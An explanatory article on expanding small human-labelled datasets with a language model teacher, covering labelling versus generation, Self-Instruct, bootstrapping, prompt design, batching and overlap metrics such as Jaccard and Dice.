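# Expanding a Small Set of Human-Labelled Examples with a Language Model, and Checking the Labels It Produces

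## From a few hundred human labels to a large training set

A label is an answer that somebody attaches to an example. The example might be an email, a court judgment or a sentence from a patient's notes, and the label might be a category, a score or a marked stretch of text. A classifier is a program that learns from pairs of examples and labels, then predicts labels for new examples. Text classifiers often need thousands of pairs, but many projects have only a few hundred. A common remedy is to show some of these to a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text that can follow written instructions), have it label or write thousands more examples, discard the output that fails some check, and train the classifier on the rest.

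A few hundred examples are rarely enough because people express the same thing in many ways and the categories of interest are often rare. For *Two Directions for Clinical Data Generation with Large Language Models* (2024), medical professionals sorted 16,194 sentences from the records of Alzheimer's patients into nine categories of signs and symptoms. Only 343 described a coping strategy, such as the use of written reminders. A random sample of 400 sentences would contain eight or nine of these on average.

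Experts who can label such material are slow and expensive. *Metric Match* (2026) estimates that an oncologist's labelling costs up to $500 an hour. In *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (2026), one domain expert took nearly six months to annotate 300 biomedical abstracts, and a model-based pipeline then labelled more than 90,000 for under $150. In *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation*, five breast surgeons spent about 1,025 hours extracting data from 1,336 cases by hand, while two physicians using a language model processed 1,734 cases in about 96 hours, including validation. Crowdworkers cost less than experts, but the total can still be large. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues paid crowdworkers about eight cents per label to judge whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants, and paid about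 a tenth of a cent per label for the same judgement from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. These figures do not show how many of the models' labels are correct.

### Teacher and student, gold and silver

The initial few hundred human-labelled examples are the seed set. The strong language model that labels or writes further examples is the teacher, and the model trained on its output is the student. In *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, for instance, Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.3 Chat find the passages in radiology reports that rule out a finding ("no evidence of dissection") and trained much smaller language models on its output. *Making Large Language Models Better Data Creators* (Lee, Pujara and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual reasons for training a student when the teacher can already do the task: the teacher may cost too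 much or respond too slowly, or privacy concerns may rule out sending data to an outside provider.

A gold label is one that a person gave or confirmed. A silver label comes from the teacher and enters the training set without anyone reviewing that particular item. In *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed labels for every sentence in 164 records of model reasoning, and a human annotator then checked each label and corrected it where necessary, which makes the final labels gold. The proposed and final labels agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, a measure that corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The annotator could see the model's labels while checking them, so this figure may overstate the model's accuracy, and the paper reports it only as "workflow concordance".

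Gold labels can be wrong too. Reviewers rechecked the routine hospital data used in *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* and disagreed with about 7.5% of the values. Hakimi and colleagues used the majority vote of their crowdworkers as the gold label and asked an expert to relabel 120 comments without seeing the votes. The expert agreed with the majority on 88.3% of the comments, and on 96.3% of those where the crowdworkers were unanimous. The crowdworkers disagreed with each other more about whether a comment was negative towards immigrants than about whether it mentioned them. So when a teacher disagrees with a gold label, the teacher is sometimes right. Wrong labels in a dataset are called label noise, whatever their source.

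### Precision, recall and F1

The running example is an invented project with invented numbers. A company has 400 replies from its AI assistant, along with the documents the assistant was supposed to rely on. People have marked every claim in the replies that the documents do not support. The company wants a detector that finds unsupported claims in new replies. Suppose it tests a detector on 200 of the 400 replies, which contain 1,000 claims, and counts the outcomes.

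| | People marked the claim as unsupported | People did not mark the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flagged the claim | 60 (true positives) | 20 (false positives) |
| Detector did not flag the claim | 40 (false negatives) | 880 (true negatives) |

Precision is the share of flagged claims that people had also marked: 60 / (60 + 20) = 0.75. Recall is the share of marked claims that the detector found: 60 / (60 + 40) = 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.67 here. The harmonic mean stays near the lower of its two inputs, so a detector that flagged all 1,000 claims, with perfect recall but a precision of 0.10, would have an F1 of only 0.18. Accuracy is a poor guide when the category is rare. The detector in the table labels 94% of the claims correctly, but a detector that never flagged anything would label 90% correctly.

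The table assumes that a flag either hits a marked claim or misses it. If the detector flags half of the passage that a person marked, somebody has to decide how much overlap counts as a hit. This requires an overlap score, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much two texts, passages or sets of labels have in common.

### Labelling existing texts and writing new ones

To get training data from its teacher, the company can either collect more real replies and have the teacher mark the unsupported claims in them, or have the teacher write replies from scratch with unsupported claims planted in known places. In the first role, the teacher is what Lee and colleagues call a labeler, which predicts a label from a text. In the second, it is a generator, which produces a text to fit a label. *Two Directions for Clinical Data Generation* calls the two approaches "data-to-label" and "label-to-data".

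When the teacher writes a text instead of labelling a genuine one, the label can still be wrong, and the text can also describe something that does not happen. In *Two Directions*, GPT-4 worked from the annotation guidelines alone and wrote a note in which a relative drives a confused father to the emergency room, where a series of tests leads to a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. The sentence about the diagnosis is sensibly labelled "cognitive assessment", but the paper points out that an emergency department is unlikely to make that diagnosis. A reviewer who only checked the label against the sentence would miss this problem.

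A collection can be unrepresentative even when each item in it looks fine. GPT-4's sentences varied far less in length than those in the expert-labelled set (a standard deviation of 4.7 tokens, or word pieces, against 12.7), and the nine categories were more evenly spread than in real patients' notes. Real text has a milder version of the problem. In the labelling half of the experiment, Llama 65B labelled 36% of sentences from an intensive-care database as "physiological changes", against 8% in the expert-labelled records. Some of that gap probably reflects the different patients, and some may be due to Llama's errors.

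The two operations also need different inputs. A labeler needs a stock of unlabelled texts that resemble the ones the student will be given. Lee and colleagues note that such texts are hard to collect in fields such as law and biomedicine. Even a large random sample may contain very few cases of a rare category. A generator can produce rare cases on demand, but only if the label alone describes what to write. For example, "Write a reply with an unsupported claim" is a usable instruction, but "Write a question whose answer is yes" gives the model almost no information about what the question should contain.

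No person reviewed either set in the Alzheimer's experiment item by item, so both carry silver labels, although the paper uses "silver" only for the Llama labels and calls GPT-4's sentences "bronze". On the task of spotting relevant sentences, adding GPT-4's sentences to the expert-labelled training data raised precision from 0.73 to 0.88 and lowered recall from 0.75 to 0.70, increasing F1 from 0.74 to 0.78. Adding Llama's labelled sentences instead left precision at 0.73 and raised recall to 0.77, for an F1 of 0.75. A clinic that wants to miss as few patients as possible might prefer the Llama result despite its lower F1.

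### Bootstrapping before language models

Self-training, which Scudder studied in 1965, expands a small labelled set by having a classifier label more of its own training data. In the version that Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) describe in *Self-Training*, a classifier learns from the labelled examples and predicts labels for the unlabelled ones. Predictions above a confidence threshold join the training set as if they were true, and a new classifier learns from the enlarged set. The cycle repeats until no unlabelled examples remain or no prediction passes the threshold. The threshold is hard to set because a low one admits many wrong labels, while a very high one relies heavily on confidence scores that a small seed set may have skewed.

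*Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (Yarowsky, 1995) is the best-known early success in language processing. The task was to tell apart two senses of one word, such as "plant" as a living thing and as a factory. Yarowsky collected 7,538 uses of "plant" and labelled the 82 with "life" nearby as living things and the 106 with "manufacturing" nearby as factories, which left 98% unlabelled. A classifier trained on these two small groups identified further words that separated them, such as "animal" and "species" for living things and "equipment" and "employee" for factories. Yarowsky used it to label the uses it could classify with high confidence, then repeated the process with the larger groups. In the final classifier, "life" and "manufacturing" were no longer among the strongest clues.

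Across twelve words, the best version of the method, which also used the tendency of a word to keep the same sense throughout a document, reached 96.5% accuracy. A similar classifier that learned from hand-labelled data without this clue reached 96.1%. The choice of seeds mattered a lot. With only two seed words, accuracy on "sake" (benefit or drink) was 59.6%, well below the 82.8% from always guessing the more common sense. Seeds from a dictionary definition raised it to 95.8%. Yarowsky reported that the loop mostly corrected its early mistakes, because it removed a use's label whenever the classifier's confidence in it fell back below the threshold, but some misleading clues became entrenched.

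Researchers who used similar loops to build word lists ran into entrenchment on a larger scale. Their programs started with a few members of a category, found the contexts in which those words occur, collected other words from the same contexts, and repeated. Curran and colleagues named the typical failure "semantic drift" in 2007. Murphy and Curran explain in *Experiments in Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping* that one word with a different main sense, or one context that fits too many words, is enough to let in more wrong entries. In *Reducing semantic drift with bagging and distributional similarity*, McIntosh and Curran (2009) give the example of a list of women's first names that picks up Iris and Rose and then starts collecting flower names. The better of their two programs started from five hand-picked words in each of ten biomedical categories. Of the first 200 words it collected, 90.3%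 were correct, compared with 82.3% of words 401 to 600 and 62.0% of words 801 to 1,000.

One remedy was to grow several lists at once and discard any word or context that qualified for two lists in the same round. This method assumes that each word belongs to only one category. Murphy and Curran concede that the assumption is plainly false, but report that the method reduces drift anyway. It also discards many good words.

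### What a prompted teacher changed

Yarowsky's classifier had no information about plants beyond what it found by starting from the seed words. A language model has already learned the language, so the seed examples mostly show it which distinctions matter for the project. It can also work from written guidelines. Hakimi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the same guidelines, word for word, that they had written for their crowdworkers.

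The errors also behave differently, because a teacher that labels a batch in one pass does not retrain on its own answers, so one mistake does not lead to another. But if it misapplies a guideline, it may do so in every similar item, leaving thousands of consistent errors in the batch from the first round. Errors can again build on one another when developers feed generated examples back into the prompt. Lee and colleagues did this to make their data more varied, and warned that later examples can end up far from the subject of the first. One scheme they tried uses every output from one round as a prompt for the next, so that only a few steps separate the seed from any later example.

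People have moved to other parts of the work. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) reports that language models did well against individual crowdworkers in early studies and against whole crowdsourcing operations in later ones. It recommends using scarce expert time on the difficult cases. Hakimi and colleagues conclude that for training labels the question is now which model to use and how to prompt it, while humans remain "essential as evaluators". A small set of gold labels therefore has several uses, and the same label cannot serve all of them.

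### Dividing the 400 replies

In the invented project, the company divides its 400 replies at random. Forty go into the teacher's prompt as worked examples. The company runs the teacher on another 160, the calibration set, and compares the teacher's answers with the gold labels to choose among prompts and set the filters' thresholds. It uses the remaining 200 only for the final test of the finished student. The student is trained on new replies that the teacher has labelled.

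If a prompt example is also in the calibration set, the teacher's prompt already contains the correct label for that example, so the teacher appears more accurate than it is. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for detecting harmful behaviour in models' written reasoning, had to exclude nine of its 13 prompt examples from scoring because they were also in its evaluation set.

The company cannot also use the 160 calibration replies as the final test. If it tries twenty prompts on them and keeps the one that scores best, part of that score will come from a chance fit to those particular replies. The 200 test replies give a fair measure only because no earlier decision depended on them.

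Keeping identical items from appearing in both the training and test sets may not be enough, because related items can leak information too. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) trained on 32,030 labels that a language model had extracted from UK employment tribunal judgments and tested on 1,128 claims that an expert had labelled, with no case in both sets. Weng and colleagues did not separate their reports by patient, reasoning that hospitals see the same patients again. That is reasonable for a tool that will stay in those hospitals, but it makes the score a weaker guide to performance on new patients. The company in the example should keep all replies from one conversation in the same set.

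To estimate how many wrong labels remain in the finished training set, the company has to draw an audit sample, a random selection of the accepted items, and have people label it afresh. The 400 replies can't provide this estimate. The calibration set is used to measure the teacher on replies that people chose at the outset, but the student learns from a later batch, and only from items that passed the filters, so the remaining errors are ones the filters missed. Using a model to label the audit sample is a weaker check, because it may make the same mistakes as the teacher. To check whether an early filter had thrown away relevant comments, Hakimi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 reread 500 of the discarded ones. It found none that mentioned immigration, and they noted that human labels on such a sample would make the check stronger.

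## How the language model expands the seed set

To label existing texts, a team writes a prompt that contains the categories, rules for the hard cases and some human-labelled examples. The team then adds an unlabelled text and asks the model to answer in a format that a program can read. To get new texts, the team gives the model seed examples as patterns and asks it to write more.

### Labelling existing texts

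*HarmThoughts* assigns exactly one of 16 labels to every sentence in 1,018 reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that some models write before they answer. The traces came from four models that had fully or partly complied with harmful requests. Each label describes what a sentence does in the reasoning, such as working out what the user wants, noting a risk, planning the next steps or filling space.

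The researchers drew up the labels while reading 691 sentences from 13 of the traces. They then gave 12 candidate annotators a screening test focused on easily confused labels, and chose the eight who scored above 60%. These eight split into two groups of four, one labelling the sentences from seven traces and the other labelling those from the remaining six. Agreement within the groups was 0.74 and 0.80 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa that works for more than two annotators. Annotators and researchers then went through the disagreements together, wrote rules for telling similar labels apart, and settled the final labels by majority vote.

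Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the full collection. Every prompt included the same label definitions, page of rules, and 13 traces with their human labels. Most of the rules set the boundaries between labels. For example, a sentence that only names a risk gets a different label from one that weighs what to do about it. Opening sentences such as "Okay, so I need to figure out" always count as an attempt to understand the request, never as filler.

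The rest of the prompt changed with each call and contained the user's original request and the numbered sentences of one trace. Claude had to return only a JSON object that mapped sentence numbers to labels, such as `{"1":"FL","2":"IA"}`. The number of entries had to match the number of sentences, so a program could catch any that Claude skipped. Claude needed the whole trace because the right label can depend on what comes later. For example, a remark that something is illegal counts as acknowledging a risk if a refusal follows, but as an empty disclaimer if the model goes on to help.

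The job used about 33.8 million input tokens and 303,000 output tokens and cost $22.38, or roughly 0.04 cents per sentence. The main text of the paper describes a prompt with one target sentence highlighted, while the appendix shows a prompt containing a whole trace. The token counts fit the appendix better, because they average about 33,000 input tokens per trace but only 593 per sentence, which is far too few to hold 13 example traces. The cost was low partly because the provider stored (cached) the unchanging part of the prompt and charged less for reusing it.

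The procedure has two weak points. First, the texts must be split into units before the model can label them, and the splitting sometimes failed. One of the example traces contains a "sentence" several hundred words long with a single label. Second, the researchers put all 13 human-labelled traces in the prompt, so they had none left to measure Claude's accuracy on traces it had not been shown. They instead compared the overall mix of labels in the human and machine sets, which is a much weaker check.

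Chacón Menke, Phan and Kamioka (2025), in *Annotating the Chain-of-Thought*, labelled a similar collection differently. They developed 20 categories by reading sample traces with some help from AI. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then gave each sentence up to three labels, producing 66,620 labels on 52,473 sentences. They ran it at temperature 0, which makes the model pick its most likely output. Allowing several labels is useful because a sentence can both state a legal concern and guess at the user's motive, and a single label would record only one of these. *HarmThoughts* objects that several labels per sentence mix up distinct behaviours. Two annotators can also agree on some of a sentence's labels but not others, so somebody has to decide how much partial agreement counts.

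To validate their categories, Chacón Menke and colleagues checked whether the labels correlated with how harmful another model rated the final answers. They found correlations in the expected directions, which suggests that the labels capture something real across thousands of sentences. But this doesn't give an estimate of how many individual labels are wrong.

### Writing new examples

*Self-Instruct* (2023) set the pattern for much of the later work on generated training data. It trained GPT-3, which at the time could only continue a text, to follow instructions, using examples that GPT-3 itself had generated. The researchers and their labmates wrote the seed set of 175 tasks. Each task had an instruction and one example, with an input (if the task needed one) and the correct output.

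GPT-3 first generated new instructions by continuing a numbered list. The prompt opened with "Come up with a series of tasks", listed eight existing instructions as tasks 1 to 8, and broke off after "Task 9:". Generation stopped when it reached number 16, if not before, so each call could produce up to seven new instructions. Each call used a new sample of eight examples, six from the human-written seeds and two from instructions that GPT-3 had generated earlier.

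Next, GPT-3 judged whether each new instruction described a classification task, meaning one with a small fixed set of possible answers. Its prompt contained 12 seed instructions for classification tasks and 19 for other tasks. When GPT-3 then wrote the instances, it wrote the input before the output for most tasks, but started with the output for classification tasks.

Finally, filters removed malformed items and any instruction too similar to one already in the pool. The remaining items joined the pool, and the cycle began again. The process produced 52,445 instructions, 300 times the size of the seed set, including 11,584 classification tasks. It also produced 82,439 instances, or about 1.6 per instruction. Generating the whole dataset cost around $600.

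### Input first or output first

For classification tasks, the researchers reversed the order and had GPT-3 write the label first, because writing the input first produced data skewed toward one label. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, GPT-3 usually wrote a grammatical sentence and correctly labelled it grammatical. A classifier trained on this data would have few examples of errors to learn from.

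The cause is that input-first generation leaves the mix of labels to the model's writing habits. The model draws a text *x* from P(*x* | task) and then a label *y* from P(*y* | *x*, task). The share of label *y* in the finished data is therefore

P(*y*) = Σₓ P(*x* | task) × P(*y* | *x*, task),

and nobody chose that number. If 95% of the sentences a model writes are grammatical, a thousand instances will contain about 50 with errors, however accurately the model labels them. Output-first generation starts from the label and draws the text from P(*x* | *y*, task). The project can then ask for 500 sentences with errors and 500 without.

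In *Self-Instruct*, GPT-3 first listed the possible labels for a task and then wrote an input for each. This corrects the balance of labels, but the text may not match the label it was written for. The mismatch can occur even in human-written examples, such as one in the output-first prompt that asks whether a document supports the claim that the US housing market is going to crash soon. The document labelled "Support" reports signs of strain and says that some economists predict a potential crash. A strict annotator would probably say that this does not support the claim. The prompt included this example every time GPT-3 wrote instances for a classification task.

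A detector trained on a balanced set may also flag far too many claims in real replies. In the invented project with 400 replies, about one claim in ten is unsupported, compared with half the claims in a balanced set of generated replies. The company can use generated replies to supply enough positive cases, but it has to set the detector's threshold on replies with the real proportion of unsupported claims.

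A project can also have one model write the examples and another label them. *ParallelPARC* (Sultan, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) did this to collect pairs of paragraphs describing analogous scientific processes, such as sonar in submarines and echolocation in bats. GPT-3.5 wrote 4,680 candidates, and the researchers kept the 4,288 that listed at least three relations shared by the two processes. Crowdworkers judged a random sample of these and accepted fewer than 30% as real analogies. The researchers then gave GPT-4 a prompt containing 30 of the judged pairs, each with the number of workers out of three who had accepted it, and GPT-4 labelled the rest.

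GPT-4 agreed with the workers' majority vote on 85.1% of the pairs that people later checked. Those were the pairs it had rated most or least likely to be analogies, so its accuracy on the pairs in between was probably lower. Still, this arrangement avoids a weakness of output-first generation, where a pair is labelled an analogy because the model was asked to produce one.

### Which examples go into the prompt

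When a language model labels a text, it can be shown the same examples every time, as in *HarmThoughts*, or the examples most similar to that text. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of picking examples, using three collections of political texts that people had already labelled: sentences from party platforms (49 categories), news reports of US protests, and reports of political violence in Pakistan. To find similar texts, a program turned each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and looked for the closest lists. The scores below are for Mistral-7B, a small open model, and average the F1 of all categories, with more weight on the common ones.

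| What the prompt contained | Party platforms | US protests | Violence in Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions only | 0.404 | 0.658 | 0.548 |
| Definitions and the nearest examples | 0.551 | 0.677 | 0.774 |
| Definitions and the nearest examples from each category | 0.513 | 0.668 | 0.719 |
| The nearest examples without definitions | 0.555 | 0.710 | 0.778 |

Choosing examples to cover every category did worse than taking the nearest examples, even though it used more examples on two of the datasets. Examples chosen at random lowered the score in every comparison. On the party platforms and the Pakistani reports, Mishra and colleagues also tried leaving out the language model and giving each text the most common label among its nearest examples. This recovered between 74% and 93% of the improvement. The examples seem to work largely as votes for a label, and the model adds most when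 the votes are split.

Most projects with a small seed set can't choose different examples for each text in this way. The three collections offered between 4,710 and 20,930 labelled examples, but in a set of 40, the nearest example to a new text may not be similar to it. Changing the examples for every text also gives up most of the saving from caching. A fixed set that covers the known hard cases is a reasonable choice for these projects, if they compare it with a prompt without examples. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim, 2026) cites a study by Bosley in which accuracy on a complicated coding scheme rose quickly with the first few examples and levelled off at around 25 to 50.

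When the model writes new texts, the examples in its prompt should vary from call to call. *Self-Instruct* notes that a prompt containing coding tasks makes the model more likely to produce further coding tasks, so a fixed set of eight examples would have kept producing the same kinds of task.

### Written rules and examples

*Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) reports evidence that a model labels better when its prompt includes the guidelines written for human annotators, as Hakimi and colleagues' prompt did. It also notes that guidelines are often incomplete.

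A short note can correct a model that departs from the codebook. Gunes and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort the titles of bills in the US Congress into policy topics. The official codebook puts abortion under civil rights, but the models often labelled those bills as health, so the researchers added a sentence saying where they belong. They tested every combination of such notes, topic descriptions and worked examples. The first addition to a bare list of topics improved the score most, while later ones usually helped little and some lowered it.

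Rules and examples can also contradict each other, usually after a project has revised its guidelines but left the old examples in the prompt. Mishra and colleagues deliberately created such a conflict by attaching each written definition to the name of a different category, so that the definition of a march might appear under "rally". With no examples in the prompt, Mistral-7B followed the new definitions for only 11% of the protest reports and kept to the original meaning of the names for 56%. With examples that kept their old labels, its F1 measured against the new definitions was about 0.02 on all three datasets. When the researchers relabelled the same examples to fit the new definitions, F1 rose to between 0.49 and 0.70.

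This is an extreme test, because real revisions seldom swap category names. Mistral-7B is also far weaker than the models a project would use as a teacher today, but the much larger Llama-3.3-70B behaved the same way in the one rearrangement tested on it. A project that changes a definition should therefore also relabel the examples in its prompt.

The result also matters when a category's name has an everyday meaning that differs from the project's. In the invented project, "unsupported" means absent from the documents, even if the claim is true. A model may tend not to apply this label to true claims. Several examples of true but undocumented claims would probably correct this better than a sentence in the rules.

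The project needs gold labels to tell whether any change to the prompt has helped. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* describes an experiment in which 20 people revised a labelling prompt without gold labels. After four or more rounds, only nine of them had improved its accuracy.

### One item per call or many

Researchers usually send the model one text at a time, which is expensive because every call repeats the instructions. Giving 100,000 texts four labels each takes 400,000 calls if each call covers one label for one text. Putting 25 texts in each call and requesting all four labels together reduces this to 4,000 calls.

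Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, tested whether labelling many tweets in one call makes the labels less accurate. They had eight models label 3,962 tweets in batches of 1 to 1,000, and measured accuracy against labels from trained assistants. For six of the models, accuracy at 100 tweets per call was within two percentage points of that at one per call, and the cost fell by more than 80%. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most 1.1 points at any batch size. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, lost 27 to 36 points in the largest batches, where they often returned output that the program could not read.

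Most models also performed only slightly worse when asked for up to ten labels per tweet, but their performance dropped more when they were asked for 25. To find out why, Pipal and colleagues padded a four-label prompt with background text until it was as long as the 25-label prompt. The models did as well with the padded prompt as with the short one, so the drop came from the number of simultaneous decisions rather than the length of the prompt.

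Other experiments found lower limits on batch size. *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026) reports that three Qwen3 models kept their accuracy on news topics only in batches of fewer than 16. On mathematical word problems the limit was eight, and accuracy fell sharply beyond these sizes. The models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but tweets may tolerate larger batches because they are short and take little work to sort. Gunes and colleagues, however, found that classifying one bill title per call was not the most accurate choice in more than half of their prompt designs. This may be because having many texts in one prompt helps a model identify the boundaries between categories, as Pipal and colleagues suggest for a similar result.

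*HarmThoughts* puts sentences from the same trace in one call because Claude needs the other sentences to label each one correctly. Batching unrelated texts only saves money, and caching already provides part of that saving.

### Feeding generated examples back

When a project calls a model hundreds of times with the same request, the answers start to repeat. Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, asked GPT-5-mini for five exam questions 200 times, each time in a new conversation. In the last 50 batches, 34% of the questions were near-duplicates of questions in the first 50 batches. The share was only 4% for ideas about sustainable packaging, so the amount of repetition depends heavily on the subject.

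Giving the model a new starting point in each prompt can reduce repetition. When Sultan and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 only for two analogous processes, it repeated itself and kept to closely related topics. They then supplied one side of each analogy from a list of 390 titles and asked for the other side in one of four broad fields. The *Self-Instruct* prompt varies through its changing sample of eight tasks, two of them generated by the model. The generated tasks broaden the range, but the model may also imitate them.

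Lingo and Chhajer instead use earlier output to discourage repetition. Each prompt lists the ten most recent ideas as things not to repeat, along with five from the most crowded areas and a count of ideas per category. The share of near-duplicates fell to zero, compared with an average of 5.6% for plain prompting. This is weak evidence of variety, because the method also rejects any idea that is too close to an earlier one, using the same threshold that defines a near-duplicate. Stronger evidence is that its ideas fell into 17 or 18 distinct groups in each run, while those from plain prompting fell into 2 to 17.

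A simpler remedy is to ask for several examples in one call, so that the model has the earlier ones in its context as it writes the next. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) found that this consistently made the data more varied and more useful. The same experiments included a program that repeatedly rewrote the prompt to get more varied wording. The wording did become more varied, but whether the data became more useful depended on the task.

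### Asking for reasoning before the label

The *HarmThoughts* prompt forbids any explanation. Many projects instead ask the model to reason step by step before it gives a label, because this helps a great deal in mathematics, but the benefit for classifying texts is small. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) tested seven ways of prompting models to classify topics, question types, sentiment and sarcasm. Plain step-by-step reasoning typically added one to three points on large models. More elaborate schemes, in which the model explores several lines of thought, often did no better than asking for the label directly, and sometimes did worse, especially on small models. Many of the methods used 10 to 100 times as many tokens as asking directly. *From LLM-anation to LLM-orchestrator* (2025) also found only marginal gains on sentiment and toxicity.

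These tasks mostly require a quick reading of a short text. To check whether a document supports a claim, however, the model has to find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim. Reasoning might help more there, but Guo and colleagues did not test such a task. One compromise is to have the model copy out the relevant passage before it gives a label. This adds one sentence to the output instead of a page of reasoning, and a reviewer can later see which passage the label is based on.

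### A prompt for the 400 replies

The company in the invented project wants its teacher to mark unsupported claims in new replies. It splits each reply into numbered sentences and sends the teacher one reply per call, with its documents.

```
SAME IN EVERY CALL
Task: Find the claims in the reply that the documents do not support.
Rules:
- Use only the documents. A true claim that is missing from them
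  is unsupported.
- A claim that contradicts the documents is unsupported.
- Greetings, questions and offers of help are not claims.
- For each sentence, first copy the most relevant passage from the
  documents. Then copy any unsupported claim exactly as it stands.
Examples: 40 replies with their documents and the correct output

Each call to the language model contains different documents and a different reply. The sentences in the reply are numbered, as in "1. You can return the lamp within 30 days. 2. Once we have it, your refund will arrive in three days."

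Return only a JSON list with one entry for each sentence.
```

The teacher might return:

```
[
  {"sentence": 1,
   "passage": "Customers may return any item within 30 days.",
   "unsupported": []},
  {"sentence": 2,
   "passage": "Refunds take up to ten working days.",
   "unsupported": ["your refund will arrive in three days"]}
]
```

The model writes from left to right, so the passage comes before the verdict and can influence it. Every sentence needs an entry, even an empty one, because otherwise a sentence without problems would look the same as one the teacher skipped. A program can check that all the numbers are there, that each passage occurs in the documents and that each claim occurs in the reply, and it can send the item back if any check fails, but these checks don't establish whether the verdict is right.

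The format requires someone to add the relevant passages to the 40 prompt examples, because people marked only the unsupported claims in the 400 replies. If those 40 resemble the rest, they contain about 200 claims, of which 20 are unsupported. Twenty is not many to illustrate every kind of error, so the company should check that they include both claims that contradict the documents and true claims that the documents never mention.

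To produce extra positive cases, the company can give the teacher a reply that people found to be fully supported, along with its documents, and ask it to rewrite the reply to include one unsupported claim of a stated kind. It also asks for an exact copy of that claim. This is output-first generation, but the teacher has more guidance than a label alone would give because the original reply fixes the subject and style.

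The company then tests versions of the labelling prompt on the 160 calibration replies, with and without the copied passage, with 10 or 40 examples, and with one or five replies per call. It should not give much weight to small differences, because the calibration set contains only about 80 unsupported claims, and each one that the teacher finds or misses moves recall by 1.25 points. A gain of one to three points, as Guo and colleagues report for reasoning, would be one or two claims.

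The company has to decide what a match is before it can count any. In the example above, the teacher copied "your refund will arrive in three days". If the human annotator had marked the whole sentence, including "Once we have it", the two would agree about the error but not about where it starts.

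## How overlap between two labels or texts is measured

In the refund example, the teacher marked seven words ("your refund will arrive in three days") and the human annotator marked the whole eleven-word sentence. The simplest score is exact match, which is 1 if two answers are identical and 0 otherwise. It gives this pair 0, the same as if the teacher had marked the wrong sentence. Other scores give partial credit for the seven shared words, but they divide by different totals, so the same pair can get different scores.

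### Jaccard and Dice

Call the set of words the teacher marked A and the annotator's set B. The Jaccard coefficient (J), also known as intersection over union or IoU, is the number of words both marked divided by the number that at least one of them marked:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = 7 / 11 = 0.64

The Dice coefficient is twice the number of shared words divided by the sum of the two lengths:

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|) = 14 / 18 = 0.78

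Dice is the same as F1, computed on words instead of claims. All seven words in the teacher's span are among the eleven in the annotator's span, so precision is 1, recall is 7/11, or 0.64, and F1 is 0.78. Many papers call this token F1, where a token is whatever unit the program counts, usually a word or part of one.

Adding the two lengths counts the shared words twice, so |A| + |B| = |A ∪ B| + |A ∩ B|. Putting this into the formula for Dice and dividing top and bottom by |A ∪ B| gives

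Dice = 2J / (1 + J), or in the other direction, J = Dice / (2 − Dice).

| J | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice (token F1) | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

A paper that requires "an overlap of 0.5" could therefore mean two different things. *MisSpans* (2026), which covers false passages in news, gives the example "Vaccines cause serious long term side effects in children." One annotator marks "cause serious long term" and the other marks "long term side effects". The two spans share two of the six words marked, so J is 0.33 and Dice is 0.50. The pair meets a threshold of 0.5 on Dice but not on J.

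"F1" can be ambiguous too. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for the passages that models give as reasons for their answers, counts a passage as found if its J with a human-marked passage is above 0.5, then calculates F1 from the number of passages found. It also reports token F1. If the vaccine spans were the only ones in a dataset, the passage F1 would be 0 and the token F1 would be 0.50.

The conversion from J to Dice works for a single pair but not for averages. Two pairs with a J of 0.5 each have the same average J as one pair that matches exactly and one with no overlap, but the average Dice is 0.67 for the first two pairs and 0.50 for the other two.

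### Short spans

If the teacher marks the whole correct span plus one extra token, J is n / (n + 1), where n is the number of tokens in the correct span. That is 0.67 for a two-token span and 0.91 for a ten-token span. Leaving out one token lowers J further, to 0.50 and 0.90. A threshold of 0.7 on J would reject the two-token span with one extra token but accept the ten-token span with four extra (10 / 14 = 0.71).

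Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Features*, collected used-car adverts in which people and a language model had marked each car's features, such as "Cruise Control". About 49% of the marked spans were one or two words long. A J threshold of 0.7 would require an exact match for these spans but allow some disagreement about longer ones.

### What counts as a token

The score of 0.64 for the refund example ignores punctuation. If the program treats the comma and the full stop as tokens, J falls to 7 / 13, or 0.54, because only the annotator marked them. Counting characters, including spaces, gives 37 / 55, or 0.67. With a threshold of 0.6, the same pair would fail if punctuation marks counted as tokens and pass under the other two methods.

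Measuring overlap in characters avoids splitting the text into words. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) uses this method to compare how people mark errors in translations. It gives half credit for a character that both annotators marked as part of an error but with different severity.

Language models differ in how they split text into tokens. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) shows that Llama-2-7B splits "Wednesday" into three tokens, while Mistral-7B keeps it as one. An error in that word therefore counts three times as much in a token score that uses Llama's tokens as in one that uses Mistral's.

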